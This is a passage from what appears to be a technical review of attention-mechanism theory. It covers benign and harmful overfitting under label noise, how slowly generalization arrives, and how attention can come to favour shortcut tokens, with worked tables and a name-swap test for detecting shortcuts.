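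If the ratio is well below this threshold, the model can still fit every training label, but mainly by memorizing noise. For inputs of two tokens, Magen and colleagues prove that the widest-margin solution then misclassifies at least one in 16 new, correctly labeled inputs. In experiments with five tokens and 10% wrong labels, test accuracy changed from poor to good near a squared ratio of 2.1/n. The theorems require an embedding dimension of at least order n² log n.

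In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Sakamoto and Sato (2024) trained only the attention mechanism and kept the prediction head fixed in roughly the right direction. Each input has one relevant token with a strong signal for the true class, some tokens with a weak signal, and some with only noise. One of the weak-signal tokens is confusing because it points to the wrong class.

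In their experiment, the model trained on 20 examples of eight tokens each, with 20% of the labels wrong.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | n × squared ratio | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Where attention goes on mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 | The relevant token |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The confusing token |
| 0.07 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | The confusing token or pure noise |

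With a strong signal, attention selects the relevant token even when the label contradicts it, so the model's predictions differ from the training labels on exactly the mislabelled examples. With a weaker signal, attention in each mislabelled example can shift towards a token that fits the false label, with little effect on the other examples. With the weakest signal, random overlaps between noise tokens hide the class signal, and selection fails on new inputs too.

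The theorem places the boundary between the first two cases at a squared ratio of order 1/n. Magen and colleagues found a boundary at the same scale, but theirs separates benign from harmful overfitting. Much of the difference probably comes from Sakamoto and Sato's fixed head, which already maps the class signal to the correct label, so training only has to direct attention to that signal. When the head is trained too, it can itself memorize the noise.

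Benign overfitting takes much longer to generalize than to fit the training data. Below the 1/n boundary, attention to the class signal grows only like n times the squared ratio, multiplied by the logarithm of training time. The time needed to generalize therefore includes a factor of order

e^(1/(n × squared ratio)).

If n times the squared ratio were 0.1, this factor would be about 22,000. The model may have perfect training accuracy throughout that time, so an attention map from an early checkpoint could show memorization even though the head later learns to select the correct tokens.

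The conditions for the benign case are also narrow. The squared ratio must be well below 1/n but at least of order d^(−1/4). If we ignore constants, these conditions allow fewer than about ten examples with 10,000 dimensions. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), from the same line of theory, also uses n times the squared ratio to bound the attention on noise.

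Sakamoto and Sato also retrained the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models on data with 10% of the labels wrong. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy stayed at 95% to 96% with 20, 200 and 1,000 training examples. On a news classification task, the model fitted all the labels, and its test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the number of examples grew. Overfitting can therefore be benign or harmful in pretrained models, but the accuracy figures don't show which tokens received attention.

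### Tokens that predict the label only in training

A noise token can help the model fit one wrong label, whereas a shortcut token predicts the label across much of the training set but not elsewhere. Suppose that film reviews are labelled by the reviewer's opinion and come from two websites, one of which publishes mostly positive reviews. If every review contains its site's name, the model can use the name to predict the label without using the reviewer's opinion.

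The selection theorems mostly avoid this problem by assuming that irrelevant tokens are independent of the label. Sakamoto and Sato's confusing token comes closer to the problem, but it indicates the wrong class in both training and test inputs, so no correlation from training disappears at test time.

The update rule nevertheless shows how attention could come to favour a shortcut. Suppose each review has ten words and half of the reviews are positive. One decisive word, "superb" or "dreadful", always matches the label. The site's name matches the label in 90% of reviews, and the other words are neutral. The model has one score and one value for each word, as in the earlier "film" example.

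The table gives each value's size after the first gradient step, in multiples of the step size, and each score's change at the second step, in multiples of the step size squared.

| Word | Value, name appears once | Score change, name appears once | Value, name appears twice | Score change, name appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive word | 0.025 | +0.0005 | 0.025 | +0.0004 |
| Site's name | 0.020 | +0.0003 | 0.040 | +0.0012 |

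The decisive word gains attention faster than the name if the name appears once per review, but if the name appears twice, its score rises almost three times as fast as the word's, even though it is less reliable. Early in training, the model then predicts the label associated with the name whenever the name and the word disagree. It is right on 90% of reviews from the original source, but on only 50% of reviews in which the name is unrelated to the label.

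Further training can correct this, because the 10% of reviews with a misleading name have a high loss, and only the decisive word can reduce it for all of them. But if the name matched the label in every training review, no example would favour the decisive word over the name. The name would keep the advantage its frequency gave it, and the training loss would still approach zero.

Zucchet and colleagues describe a related case in which associative recall models learned to choose the most frequent value in the input. This shortcut depends on a pattern in the whole input, so the result doesn't directly show how attention treats a single misleading token.

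Whether attention to a shortcut counts as successful selection depends on the goal. If the goal is accurate prediction on similar data, a token that predicts the label is a reasonable choice. Even then, the site's name in the example would not qualify under the definition from Candès and colleagues, because it adds no information once the decisive word is known. If some reviews had no decisive word, the name would add information, and selecting it would be statistically correct for the training distribution but could still fail on reviews from elsewhere.

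The stronger claim is that attention selects the tokens on which the correct output depends. By that standard, selecting the site's name is a failure even if it improves accuracy on every available test from the same two sites. This failure differs from polarization and attention sinks because the token receives attention for the information it carries, and the model's output depends on that information.

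Attention maps and removal tests therefore cannot identify this kind of error by themselves. A better test is to swap the site names between positive and negative reviews and leave the opinions unchanged. If the predictions change with the names, the head has learned to select a token that predicts the label without determining it.
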